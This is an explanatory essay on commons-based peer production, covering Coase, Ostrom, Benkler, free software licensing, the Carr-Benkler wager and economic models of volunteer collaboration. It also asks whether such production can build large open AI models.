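# Commons-based peer production and whether it can sustain large-scale software and AI

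## Background on firms, commons and AI models

Commons-based peer production is a way of making information goods, such as programs and encyclopedias, in which many people choose their own tasks, without prices or managers directing them, and leave the result open for others to use. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler named the practice in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002) and described it as a third model of production beside markets and firms. He based his method on the economist Ronald Coase's explanation, from the 1930s, of why firms exist. The most cited examples are still Linux, a free operating system with a penguin mascot, and the online encyclopedia Wikipedia. Large AI models have reopened the subject because their makers trained them partly on what such volunteers wrote and because some companies now publish models for anyone to download.

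### Why firms exist

In the economics that Coase learned as a student in London, prices coordinate production. When bread grows scarce, its price rises, and bakers make more without anyone ordering them to. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled two facts that seemed to conflict with this account. Businesses paid managers to coordinate, although his teacher held that competition did all the coordinating an economy needed. The West also had some extremely large factories that ran to a plan, although many Western economists thought it impossible to run Russia as one big factory, as Lenin had proposed. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) pointed out that a workman who moves from one department to another goes because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed.

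He answered that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out the going prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect the work and settle any dispute. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of defining, bargaining over and enforcing an exchange, which are separate from the price of the thing exchanged.

A café owner who needs help on Saturdays could buy each task separately, finding one person to steam milk at nine and another to clear tables at ten, but she would have to agree a price and check the work each time. The bargaining would take up the morning even if every price were fair. So she hires a waiter for a wage, replacing dozens of contracts with one in which the waiter agrees to do what she asks, within limits. She also doesn't have to decide on Monday what she will want done on Saturday. Coase gave some weight to this point. The longer a contract for services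 runs, the less the buyer can specify in advance, so the two sides agree on the limits and leave the details for later. The same owner probably uses an outside bookkeeper for her accounts, because agreeing terms once a year takes little time.

Management has its own costs, which is why the whole economy is not one firm. As a firm grows, each extra task becomes harder to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where best to use workers and machines. In Coase's account, a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it. An invention can change both the cost of organising work within a firm and the cost of using the market. Coase's example was the telephone, which makes a scattered business easier to run and so favours large firms. But if it cuts the cost of using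 the market by more, firms will shrink. It is similarly uncertain whether the internet favours larger or smaller firms.

Coase also considered whether firms might exist because people like working under a boss and will accept lower pay to do it. He thought this unlikely to matter much, since most people seemed to want to be their own boss. He did not ask what people might produce together without a boss or pay. By 2002 programmers had been doing roughly that for years, and Benkler argued that a theory with only two options, the market and the firm, could not explain their work.

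### Rival and nonrival goods

A sandwich is a rival good, because whoever eats it leaves none for anyone else. A program or a text is nonrival, because one person can use it without leaving less for others. Goods also differ in whether they are excludable, meaning that the owner can keep out people who have not paid. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into private goods, which are rival and excludable, and public goods, which are neither. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) explained why she and her husband, Vincent Ostrom, had found two categories too few. They used four and treated both properties as matters of degree.

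| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater, forests | Public goods: knowledge, weather forecasts |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods: food, clothing | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

A program always belongs in the right-hand column, but its row depends on law and secrecy. It is a toll good if a company sells licences and hides the code, and close to a public good if the company publishes the code for anyone to copy. Charging for a nonrival good excludes people whom it would cost almost nothing to serve, but giving it away leaves open who will pay for the first copy, which may have taken years of work. Copyright and patents, public funding, and peer production are three ways to get that first copy made. In peer production, the people who make it do so for reasons other than its sale price.

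### Commons, open access and the public domain

Benkler (2006) writes in *The Wealth of Networks* that under property, the law gives one owner the right to decide how a resource is used. A commons has no such owner. Anyone in some group may use the resource, and any limits apply equally to all of them. The group may be a single village or the whole world, and its rules may be elaborate or absent. Highways, for example, are a commons that is open to everyone and heavily regulated.

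Open access means that a resource has no boundary and no rules. For example, anyone may breathe in the air. Garrett Hardin was describing open access when he made the phrase "the tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968. *Reflections on the Commons* recounts that he imagined a pasture "open to all". Each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals.

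Real pastures often worked differently. Ostrom (1990), drawing on fieldwork by the anthropologist Robert Netting, described Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. On 1 February 1483, its residents signed articles setting up an association to regulate the mountain pasture, the forests and the waste land. An outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no grazing rights with it. Under a rule of 1517, no citizen could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced the rule kept half of the fines. Cheating was hard because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many cows it sent up, so someone had to count them as they went. The land stayed productive for centuries. The villagers also had private property, including their gardens, grainfields and vineyards.

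Arrangements like Törbel's are common property. Members share the resource among themselves but exclude outsiders as an owner would, so the legal scholar Carol Rose preferred not to call them commons. Software and encyclopedias can be open to everyone because using them does not deplete them.

The public domain, by contrast, holds works that no copyright covers, which anyone may use on any terms. A program in the public domain stays available permanently, but improved versions of it may not. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes how a middleman can change such a program, a little or a lot, and sell the result as a proprietary product. The people who buy it lose the freedom that the original author gave. Törbel's rules protected its pasture from overgrazing, while a software commons needs rules to keep later versions from becoming proprietary.

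### Free software, copyleft, Linux and Wikipedia

Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began writing a free operating system called GNU in 1984. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Studying or changing a program requires access to its source code, the form programmers prefer to work on. Anyone may sell free software, and a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify as free.

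"Open source" covers nearly the same programs as "free software". Benkler recounts that its supporters chose the term later to drop the politics and present shared development simply as a way of producing good software.

Stallman could not write a whole operating system alone, and he wanted other people's additions to stay free. Copyleft, the legal device he used, works through copyright:

1. The author keeps the copyright, so that copying or changing the program requires permission.
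2. A licence gives everyone that permission in advance.
3. The permission has a condition. Anyone who distributes a changed version must do so under the same licence, source code included.
4. Anyone who breaks the condition loses the permission and infringes the copyright.

The best-known licence of this kind is the GNU General Public License, or GPL. It requires people to share their changes only if they distribute the program. A company can therefore run a modified version on its own servers without sharing its changes, and the GNU Project wrote the Affero GPL to cover such services. According to the GNU Project, copyleft also helps programmers release improvements they make at work. An employer may want to sell an improvement, but when it learns that it can lawfully distribute it only as free software, it usually releases it rather than throwing it away. This is an advocate's account,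 though the incentive it describes is real. Many free programs use looser licences without the share-alike condition. By Benkler's figure, more than 85 percent of active free software projects in the mid-2000s used the GPL or a similarly structured licence.

Strictly speaking, Linux is a kernel, the central part of an operating system. It divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among running programs. Linus Torvalds began it in 1991 and released it under the GPL. Combined with GNU and other free components, it now runs most of the world's web servers.

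Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers have written and policed since 2001, and almost anyone can edit it. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers, and the text has a licence with a share-alike condition much like copyleft.

### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first gather web pages, books, public code and reference works such as Wikipedia, then remove duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

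Then comes pretraining, usually the largest stage. The model starts as a fixed design, its architecture, filled with billions of random numbers. These numbers are the weights. Given the start of a sentence, the model puts out a probability for every token that might come next, and the training software compares that forecast with the token that did come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

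penalty = −ln p(next token, given the text before it)

The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a one in two chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a one in a hundred chance. The software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, then repeats the process on more text, through trillions of tokens. Thousands of chips share this work and constantly exchange results.

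After pretraining, a model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then adjust the same weights using sample conversations, people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and tasks a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test.

Serving is the last stage, and it continues for as long as people use the model. Someone has to load the weights onto chips and run the model for every piece of every answer. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than an ordinary PC holds in memory. The weights are a nonrival file, but the chips are rival because the time one user takes on them is unavailable to others. Wikipedia's servers can send the same stored page a million times at little cost, but a model has to compute each reply.

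### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's, and users send requests through a website or programming interface. In the Ostroms' terms, a closed model is a toll good. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on suitable hardware and adapt it with further training, as far as the licence permits. However, they usually cannot find out exactly which texts it was trained on, or reproduce it. For that they need a fully open model, which comes with its training code and data, or enough of them for others to repeat the work.

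The difference matters because a programmer can find a faulty line in Linux's source code and fix it, but nobody can do the same with a model's weights by reading through billions of numbers. Full releases are also rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the official definition of open-source AI requires. One exception comes from a public consortium in Switzerland, which trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

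That official definition is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves open-source licences, published *The Open Source AI Definition* in 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must make the code and weights freely available and describe the training data, but need not release all of the data. The description must be good enough that "a skilled person can recreate a substantially equivalent system", according to a draft quoted in Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024). While the definition was still in draft, the Initiative acknowledged in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that the training data requirement had set off "a heated debate".

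Both sides start from the old idea that source code is the form people prefer to work on when they change a program. In the answers that accompany *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative argues that training data does not fit that description, since practitioners who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. Much of the text also belongs to other people, and a developer may have no right to republish it. Critics who want the data released reply that nobody can properly study a model, or rebuild it with a flaw removed at the source, without knowing what went into it. The Initiative is right about adapting a model, but its critics have the stronger argument about making one, and volunteers who can only adapt models will depend on whoever trains the next version. By November 2026, the Initiative had begun a series of meetings on the definition's future,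 according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

In 2002, a volunteer could write code for Linux on the same PC she used for email, and Benkler's theory relies on millions of people already owning such machines. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. It is unclear whether peer production, which grew up around cheap computers, can build and maintain models that need this much hardware.

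## What counts as commons-based peer production

In *The Wealth of Networks*, Benkler describes commons-based peer production as "radically decentralized, collaborative, and nonproprietary". Participants are scattered and only loosely connected, and they share both their resources and what they produce. This definition is narrower than the way people now use "peer production", which can refer to Wikipedia, restaurant reviews and sometimes any website whose users write most of it.

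"Commons-based" means that everyone may use the inputs and outputs on equal terms, and no owner can exclude anyone. "Peer production" means that people choose their own tasks.

In peer production, people choose for themselves what to do and coordinate by watching and talking to each other. Choice alone isn't enough, because people in a market also choose for themselves. Benkler calls the ideal market the most pervasive form of decentralisation, but people in a market adjust to one another through prices. He illustrates peer production with a photo-retouching program. One person writes it and publishes the code, a second complains in an online forum that it can't change colours, and a third reads the complaint and adds the feature without being hired or told to.

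Work can be commons-based without being peer production. A photographer who gives her pictures to the public domain adds to a commons, but she has worked alone. Whether the reverse is possible depends on which of Benkler's usages one follows. In 2002 he allowed that peers might work together inside a company that kept the results. In 2006 he treated peer production as one kind of commons-based production, which excluded anything proprietary. The older usage is more convenient for sorting cases because it lets one ask separately whether a project is commons-based and whether it is peer production.

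### Six ways to organise production

*Coase's Penguin* derives its definition by comparing costs. Benkler takes up Coase's question of whether it is cheaper to get something done through a market or under a manager, and adds a third option, "peering", or organising the work among peers. He also draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1967 that people leave a resource without property rights for as long as defining and enforcing those rights would cost more than they would gain. Together, the two questions give six arrangements, shown here with Benkler's examples and simplified headings.

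| | Property rights are worth their cost | Property rights cost more than they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| **Buying and selling is cheapest** | Markets: farmers' markets | Commons: ideas and facts, roads |
| **Managing is cheapest** | Firms: cars, shoes | Common property: Swiss pastures |
| **Peering is cheapest** | Proprietary peering: Xerox's Eureka | Peer production: NASA Clickworkers |

A farmer can own a crate of apples and sell it at a posted price, so a market works. Building a car takes thousands of steps that must fit together, and managers can coordinate them more cheaply than separate contracts could. Collecting a toll on every street would cost more than it was worth, so streets stay open and travellers pick their own routes. Dividing a mountain pasture among private owners may also cost more than it is worth, but somebody has to limit the number of cows, so the villagers organise.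 For information, Benkler also counts the harm done when intellectual property keeps people from using a work or building on it. This puts more cases in the right-hand column, where property isn't worthwhile.

The table shows where peer production would fit but doesn't prove that it is ever the most efficient choice. Benkler acknowledges that Coase's theory is fairly easy to extend to a third option once one assumes that option exists. The six boxes are pure types, and he expects real organisations to mix them.

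### Eureka and Clickworkers

Xerox used to send its photocopier technicians out with manuals. The engineers who designed a machine were supposed to have foreseen every way it could fail, and the technician's job was to find the fault in the manual and carry out the listed steps. Machines in the field broke in ways the manual didn't cover. Eureka was the company's answer:

1. A technician who met an unfamiliar fault posted a question on a network open to all Xerox technicians.
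2. Any technician who had seen something similar could post a fix.
3. Experienced technicians reviewed the fix and advised on whether to try it.
4. The technician who tried it reported whether it had worked.
5. The whole exchange went into a database for the next person with the same fault.

Xerox's Eureka network was peer production, but it was not commons-based. The technicians who used it drew salaries, but no manager assigned them questions. Xerox paid nothing extra for answers, and the technicians instead set up a system of authorship credit and honour. Eureka was not a commons because Xerox owned the network and its database.

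In Clickworkers, an experiment by the US space agency NASA, members of the public used a website to mark craters on maps of Mars, classify craters that others had marked, or search for "honeycomb" terrain. Each task took a few minutes. One software engineer ran the site part-time, with occasional help from two scientists. More than 85,000 people visited in the first six months, and the site logged 1.9 million entries. An early study found that people who came only once had done 37 percent of the work.

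Many of those entries covered the same craters by design. Software averaged the markings, so one person's slip carried little weight. The organisers also discarded the work of an art student who had drawn concentric circles for a class assignment. NASA's analysis found the volunteers' combined result "virtually indistinguishable" from the markings of a geologist with years of experience. That is a strong result, but the task was narrow, and anyone with decent eyesight can find the rim of a crater. Averaging works when every volunteer is attempting the same thing, so it wouldn't work for a paragraph of an encyclopedia or a piece of an operating system.

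### The limits of Benkler's claim

Benkler claimed that peer production was distinct from firms and markets and had systematic advantages in finding the right people for creative work. He did not predict that it would replace either, or say that it was always the more efficient way to make information. He wrote that the question of when its advantages outweigh the reliability of money and orders as motivators was "a matter for more detailed study".

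He also made no claim about ordinary material goods. His article opens by imagining economists in the 1950s who advise the US president to support volunteers in building cars, and he supposes they would probably have ended up in a psychiatric ward. The theory depends on the main raw material being nonrival, which is true of existing code but not of steel.

### Testing the definition on hard cases

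Contributors to peer production can be paid. Benkler's most important example is academic science, where researchers earn salaries but mostly choose their own projects and publish into a literature that he describes as a commons. The astronomer Williams (2026) states in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that volunteering is common in peer production but not necessary.

Whether an engineer's work on a free program counts as peer production depends partly on who chose the task. Benkler imagines an IBM engineer who works on Linux at home in the evenings and gains skills that help her career. Her work meets both halves of the definition. If her manager tells her to write a particular component, the code still goes into the commons, but her work no longer meets the peer half. The project may still meet it. Benkler's *Peer Production and Cooperation*, a later handbook chapter, counts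 IBM's work on Apache, a free web server, as commons-based peer production. IBM neither started nor hosts Apache, and its ownership of code gives it no authority over how the others work. A project can therefore qualify even when one contributor's work does not, which matters for Linux because many of its developers have employers.

An amateur who uploads a video to YouTube decides what to film and usually gets no fee, so the video meets the peer half of the definition, unlike a film studio's trailer. Most videos don't meet the commons half, because viewers can watch them but have no general right to copy and re-edit them, and because the company sets the site's rules. In the handbook chapter, Benkler calls such sites "firm-hosted peer production". His clearest example is Yelp, whose users choose which restaurants to review and aren't paid, while the company keeps its claims over the database.

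A company can own a site and still leave the commons intact. Internet Brands owned Wikitravel, a travel guide written by volunteers, and ran advertising on it. The text had an open licence, so when the editors grew unhappy with the company's policies, they copied all of it and started again as Wikivoyage. YouTube's users could not move the whole collection this way, because each could take only their own videos.

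Paid crowd work meets neither half of the definition. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a customer posts thousands of small tasks, such as labelling images, and pays a little for each. Workers choose which tasks to do, but they choose by price, and the results go to the customer. Benkler puts most weight on the fact that the customer has also worked out in advance what needs doing and how, so the workers only carry it out.

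Clickworkers fits that test poorly, because NASA had also decided what to mark and how to mark it. The handbook chapter therefore discusses the Mars project under crowdsourcing, although it was the model of peer production in the 2002 table. So the peer half has a loose version, which requires only that people volunteer for tasks without prices or orders, and a strict version, which also requires that they help decide what the tasks are. Linux and Wikipedia meet both. The strict version is closer to Benkler's argument, because much of the advantage he claims for peers comes from people noticing work that no manager had thought of.

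A company that trains a model alone and then releases the weights fails the peer half, because its employees did the work under managers, and meets the commons half only if the licence is open enough. For the commons half, Benkler requires only equal access under equal rules. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, considers open weights necessary but not sufficient, since the data and computing power behind them may stay closed and users may have no say in how the resource is run. Garrido-Merchán's example of peer production in AI is Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech that volunteers contribute to the public domain. It easily meets the loose version of the peer half, but it is less clear that it meets the strict one, since contributors mostly read out sentences that the site shows them.

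The last case is a network that pays its contributors in tokens. *Benkler on Calacanis's wallet*, a 2006 Rough Type post, reprints Benkler's side of an argument with the technology writer Nicholas Carr. In it, Benkler compares two file-sharing systems. Mojo Nation rewarded participants with "mojo", which they could exchange for other things. BitTorrent did not, and Benkler offered its greater success as evidence that payment was unnecessary. A token that people can exchange for something of value works as a price. A network that relies on such tokens to attract contributors therefore fails the peer half, even though everyone joins by choice. The same applies to networks that pay people to help train AI models. Whether such a network meets the commons half depends on who may use what it makes.

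### The Carr-Benkler wager

The argument with Carr turned into a bet. It had begun a few days earlier with *Calacanis's wallet and the Web 2.0 dream*, a post on Carr's blog Rough Type, in which he doubted that the best volunteers would go on working for nothing. Jason Calacanis, an entrepreneur whose company was one of the first to pay bloggers, had just offered to hire the most active users of sites like Digg, where readers chose the day's news stories. Carr argued that these people had a price, even if they weren't yet charging it, because a small group did most of the work on such sites and anyone could measure each member's share.

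Benkler replied with terms for the bet. On 1 August 2008, one to three judges would pick the most influential sites in a major category, such as news filtering or images, and decide whether they were peer production processes or "price-incentivized systems". Benkler predicted that the major sites would be mainly peer-based. Carr thought two years was too short, so the date moved to August 2011, but nobody ever appointed the judges.

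In May 2012, Carr and Benkler each claimed to have won their bet. In *Pay up, Yochai Benkler*, Carr argued that teams of wage earners now wrote the most popular blogs and that television networks, studios and record companies made the most popular videos on YouTube. He said that even the largest open-source projects relied on many salaried developers. He conceded that Benkler was right about Wikipedia and photography but called them exceptions.

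In *Carr-Benkler wager revisited*, Benkler answered with a list of sites and their traffic ranks. YouTube stood third, far ahead of Netflix at 101st and Hulu at 214th, which both showed professional work. Digg had declined, but it had lost to Reddit, which also ran on unpaid contributions, not to Calacanis. Among the top twenty sites in the United States, Benkler scored ten for himself and three for Carr, and treated the other seven, mostly search engines and portals, as neutral. Tech News and Analysis' *The Carr-Benkler wager and the peer-powered economy* (2012) also declared Benkler the winner, on the grounds that users created most of the value on Facebook and Twitter and very few did so for a salary.

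Carr and Benkler disagreed about what would make a site peer-produced, but hardly about the facts. Carr restated the bet as a contest between commercial entities and loose, unmanaged groups of unpaid contributors, and on that wording a company like YouTube counts in his favor. Benkler objected that peer production is still peer production when somebody makes money from it. Carr also looked at which videos drew the largest audiences, while Benkler looked at which sites did.

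The original terms favour Benkler because they depended on whether sites paid for contributions, and Facebook and Reddit mostly did not. But he had offered the bet as a test of whether *commons-based* peer production would last, and the terms left out the commons requirement. Companies owned nearly all the sites on his list and controlled what happened to the contributions. Under his full definition, Wikipedia would have been the only one of his ten wins among the top twenty to count.

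## The argument that volunteers match talent to tasks better than managers do

Benkler argued that peer production's main economic advantage is that it matches the right person to a piece of creative work more often than a manager or a labour market would. He asked sceptical readers to assume for ten pages that people had some reason to contribute, and argued that they would then produce more than if they worked for firms or traded in markets. He called this a working hypothesis and supported it with examples rather than measurements.

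### What prices and orders leave out

The argument starts from how much people differ. A factory can check that a worker is fit to pull a lever all day and ignore any other differences. Benkler thought that in creative work the differences are too large to ignore, and that they shift as people's experience, attention and free hours change. A programmer who has just spent a month on printer software may be the best person available to fix a printer fault, but perhaps only until she forgets the details.

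A volunteer knows better than anyone else when she is free and what she wants to work on. Her employer can see her degree and job title, but not that she has a free evening on Thursday and a printer that annoys her. Project Gutenberg, which puts out-of-copyright books online, relied on this kind of knowledge. Volunteers picked the books they wanted to convert, and the founder only checked the copyright. Someone who loved a forgotten novel could offer to convert it, though no publisher would have known to ask her.

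Markets and firms both have to simplify information about people. A buyer and a seller must describe work in standard terms before they can price it. In Benkler's example, law firms pay new graduates much the same salary although their ability and drive vary widely. Standard descriptions are least accurate for work that depends on opportunities nobody could foresee when signing the contract. In a firm, an employee treats her manager's instructions as the information that matters. This makes it easy to decide what to do, but the decision leaves out whatever she knew that the manager didn't.

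Benkler calls both methods "lossy", a word engineers use for compression that saves space by discarding detail. He defines perfect information as leaving no uncertainty that anyone could reduce. He calls the amount by which a way of organising work falls short of this its "information opportunity cost".

Participants in peer production get more detail from mailing lists and comments on each other's work than they would from a price or an order, but following them takes a lot of attention. Benkler counted that attention, and the upkeep of the website or mailing list, as equivalent to a firm's management costs, and he accepted that these costs might outweigh the benefit. Firms can also recover some of what they lose, for instance through bonuses, but Benkler doubted that this would be enough because a firm still has to specify what a bonus rewards.

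### What the boundaries of firms keep apart

Firms would misplace some talent even if managers knew who was best at everything. A firm gets its people through contracts and its materials through property, so its staff work mostly with each other and with what it owns. Suppose the best employee of one firm could use its database to make something worth $10,000, and an employee of another firm could make something worth $12,000 from the same data. By Benkler's reasoning, the second person will get the job only if hiring her, or licensing the database to her employer, costs less than the $2,000 difference, whereas in an open project she could start without either transaction.

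A common pool also allows more combinations. If two people work at separate firms and each firm owns one text, there are two possible pairings of people and texts. If both people and both texts are in one pool, there are nine combinations, because either person, or the two together, can use either text or both. For *a* people and *r* texts, the count is (2^a − 1)(2^r − 1), which passes a million with ten of each. Benkler did not give a formula, but he concluded that returns grow faster than the pool. He added that the effect changes dramatically when the resource is rival, such as a lathe.

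The count of combinations overstates the benefit. Most of the million are worthless, and somebody has to find the good ones.

### When a larger pool stops helping

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the cost of searching limits the gain from a larger pool. Suppose that a task needs one person, and that each candidate's fit for it is a random draw from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. In this distribution most people score low and a few score very high. The expected score of the best of *n* people is:

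1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The last term, 1/*n*, is how much the *n*th person raises the best score on average. She has a one in *n* chance of being the best so far, and if she is, she beats the previous best by 1 on average. The best of 10 people scores about 2.9 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 7.5.

Now suppose that it costs 0.01 to screen each person, by reading or testing a sample of her work.

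| People screened | Expected best score | Cost of screening | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.10 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.00 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 10.00 | −2.51 |

The net gain peaks near 100 people, where the benefit of adding another candidate about equals the effort of screening her. It turns negative at a little over 700 people. The pool helps only while screening takes little effort. If screening took a tenth as much effort, the best size would be about 1,000 people, with a net gain of about 6.5.

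A large pool also helps only if talent varies a lot. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the mean would still be 1, but the best of 10 people would score about 1.8 and the best of 1,000 just under 2, so there would be little reason to look beyond the first ten. Benkler recognised this limit and wrote that ordinary pay could outweigh the advantage of a large pool where a job needs steady, fairly standard effort more than unusual talent.

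Self-selection can reduce the cost of screening. If only 50 of the 1,000 people apply, including the best person, screening costs 0.50 and the net gain is about 7. But if all 1,000 overrate themselves and apply, the project makes a loss again. So the benefit of a large pool depends heavily on how well people judge their own abilities.

### Misjudged ability and duplicated work

People do misjudge their own abilities, and Benkler suggested that this is partly why employers ask for formal credentials. He answered that nearly every successful peer project has some way to catch the mistakes, such as review by other participants or the averaging that NASA used for its crater maps. He also thought the problem was smaller for some tasks. Most people can tell whether a comment on Slashdot, a technology news site, is worth reading, so the site mainly needs to find people with a few minutes to spare.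 Fixing a bug takes a rarer skill, so more volunteers will wrongly believe they have it, and whoever checks their work needs it too. This is a problem for his argument, because a large pool of volunteers is most valuable for skilled work, which is also the hardest to check.

Another objection is that volunteers will waste effort by doing the same job twice. Benkler replied that much of the time spent on peer production would otherwise have been spent watching television, so society loses little when some of it is duplicated. He also argued that duplication is useful, because if one version of a component fails, another may work, and a project can choose between finished solutions instead of committing to one in advance. The first reply is weaker, because it does not help a project whose volunteers have written the same feature twice and left another unwritten.

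In *The Economics of Social Production*, a chapter of his 2006 book, Benkler argues that peer production can also tolerate some waste because nobody is priced out of a free program. Suppose a program could be worth $10 million to its potential users, but its price excludes people who would have got $2 million of that value. A free program worth $8 million after the cost of making it would then benefit society at least as much.

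Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2021) later compared the effects of duplication and managers' mistakes in a simulation, reported in *Division of Labor Through Self-Selection*. They modelled 50 workers and 50 tasks and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In one version, a manager filled each vacant task with the best worker available. In the other, each worker took the task she was best at, regardless of anyone else's skills. If several workers chose the same task, only the best one's work counted, and a task that nobody chose contributed nothing.

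Self-selection left some tasks crowded and others empty. The manager made a different mistake. Assignments were permanent, so filling a vacancy today could block a better match when the next worker or task appeared. Raveendran and colleagues found that self-selection produced better matches only under a particular combination of conditions:

- Each worker was very good at a few tasks and poor at the rest.
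- The tasks did not depend on one another.
- All the tasks were open from the start, but nobody could foresee when workers would become available.

A volunteer software project with a public list of open tasks can come close to this, since specialists turn up without notice. When all the workers and tasks were present at once, a manager who could calculate the best overall assignment did better than workers choosing their own tasks.

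This baseline comparison tests only part of Benkler's argument, because it left out the two advantages he cared about most. The manager could see everyone's skills perfectly, and both methods drew on the same 50 people. Raveendran and colleagues then examined imperfect information about skills and talent pools of different sizes. They concluded that self-selection can still do better in other conditions if workers know more than managers about their own skills, or if choosing a task makes them work harder. The baseline shows that free choice does not in itself match people with tasks better, so the case for it has to rest on private knowledge, a larger pool or stronger motivation. Raveendran and colleagues also found that self-selection improves when people avoid crowded tasks or choose those where they would make the most difference. A project can encourage this by showing who is already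 working on what.

### Whether free software depends on hierarchy

The year before Benkler's article appeared, the legal scholar McGowan (2001) argued in *Legal Implications of Open-Source Software* that a project's need for hierarchy depends on its complexity. A simple, cheap program may need little coordination, but complex projects such as GNU/Linux do need it, he wrote, and "are in fact characterized by hierarchy". If he is right, the best-known example of production without managers has something like managers. In his account, though, such projects still differ from ordinary firms, and they use hierarchy and copyright in ways that earlier theory had not foreseen.

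Benkler agreed that Linux has a hierarchy but placed it at integration, the stage where reviewers check and combine contributions. Programmers still choose what to write, and reviewers decide only whether to accept it. Because integration is a limited job, he argued, volunteers can do it without owning the finished product. In 2006 he added that Linus Torvalds's authority over the kernel was "persuasive, not legal or technical". Torvalds can refuse a change, but he can't stop anyone from distributing a version that includes it, and users can choose that version.

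McGowan's description of Linux is accurate, but it weakens the matching argument less than it might seem to. Benkler argues that a firm loses information when a manager assigns work without knowing who would do it best. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects finished work avoids that mistake. She still influences what people choose to work on, since few programmers will spend a month on a feature she is likely to reject. She may also turn down a good idea because she doesn't understand it. The right to publish a rival version only partly solves these problems, because the programmer still has to persuade other people to use and maintain it.

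### Where open collaboration is viable

Volunteers who are well matched to a job will still not take it on unless it is worth their while. In *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*, Baldwin and von Hippel (2011) worked out when it is likely to be. They studied designs, meaning the instructions for making something. A program, unlike a car, is almost the same thing as its design.

They compared single users, who design something for their own use, with producers, who design it to sell, and with open collaborations, whose members share the work and publish the result for anyone to use. Design cost covers the work of deciding what the design must do, splitting up the problem, solving the parts and putting them back together. Communication cost is the cost of passing information about the design between people in different organisations. If production and transaction costs are the same for everyone, an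 arrangement is viable when every participant it needs expects that:

value of the design > design cost + communication cost

In an invented example, a program for controlling workshop machinery would cost $50,000 to write. Each of 100 workshops needs one part of it, which would cost the workshop $500 to write and be worth $600 to it. The other parts would be worth another $2,000 to each workshop.

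A workshop working alone will not spend $50,000 to gain $2,600, so it writes only the part it needs. It doesn't have to talk to anyone to do this, so the cost of communication doesn't matter.

A producer can spread the cost over many customers. Baldwin and von Hippel assume that patents or secrecy give the producer a monopoly on its design. If it expects to earn $60,000 after production and transaction costs, it can go ahead as long as it spends less than $10,000 finding out what customers want and telling them about the program.

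In an open collaboration, each workshop writes its own part and shares it. If a workshop expects to get half of the remaining value from the others in return, sharing is worth $1,000 to it, and it will take part as long as communication costs it less than that. Together the workshops cover the full $50,000. In general, a group can take on a design many times larger than its average member could afford alone, and people who join to learn, have fun or build a reputation raise the limit further. Some workshops may take the program and contribute nothing. Open projects usually tolerate this because excluding them would raise communication costs and drive away some contributors.

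Baldwin and von Hippel's results can be set out as follows, provided that the work can be divided.

| | Communication is cheap | Communication is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **One user can afford the design** | Single users, producers and open collaborations | Single users, and producers if sales cover both costs |
| **One user can't afford it, but sales would cover it** | Producers and open collaborations | Producers, if sales cover both costs |
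| **Sales would not cover it** | Open collaborations, if they have enough members | None |

The boundaries between these arrangements move when their production and transaction costs differ. Producers have an advantage where a product and the factory that makes it must be designed to fit closely together. Open collaborations save on setting prices, collecting payments and guarding secrets, although large ones spend something on enforcing their licences and controlling who may change the master copy. The analysis also assumes that people can estimate costs and benefits in advance and that collaborators are not competing over the design. It shows which arrangements are possible, but not which would produce the best design.

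An open collaboration loses its advantage if the design can't be divided. If the workshop program had to be written in one piece, whoever wrote it would bear the full $50,000 cost for a benefit of $2,600, however cheap communication was. Only a producer with enough customers, or a user large enough to pay for the whole design, would have reason to make it. Such a user might be a manufacturer that would save a few cents on each of millions of items. The higher the cost, the fewer organisations of either kind there are, and above some level nobody will make the design.

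Baldwin and von Hippel expected cheaper computing and communication to make many more designs feasible for users and collaborations. Their forecast is less reliable for designs such as large AI models, because developers have used cheaper computing to attempt much bigger calculations.

People's decisions also affect how far a design can be divided. Splitting it into parts at the start can be expensive, as it was for IBM's System/360 computers. Linux avoided much of that cost by starting with a small core that other people could add parts to later. Patients can do some of the work even in drug development, which seems suited only to producers. Baldwin and von Hippel describe patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, who ran their own trial of lithium using a website and tools from the company PatientsLikeMe. Testing accounts for a large share of a drug's cost, and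 the patients took over part of it.

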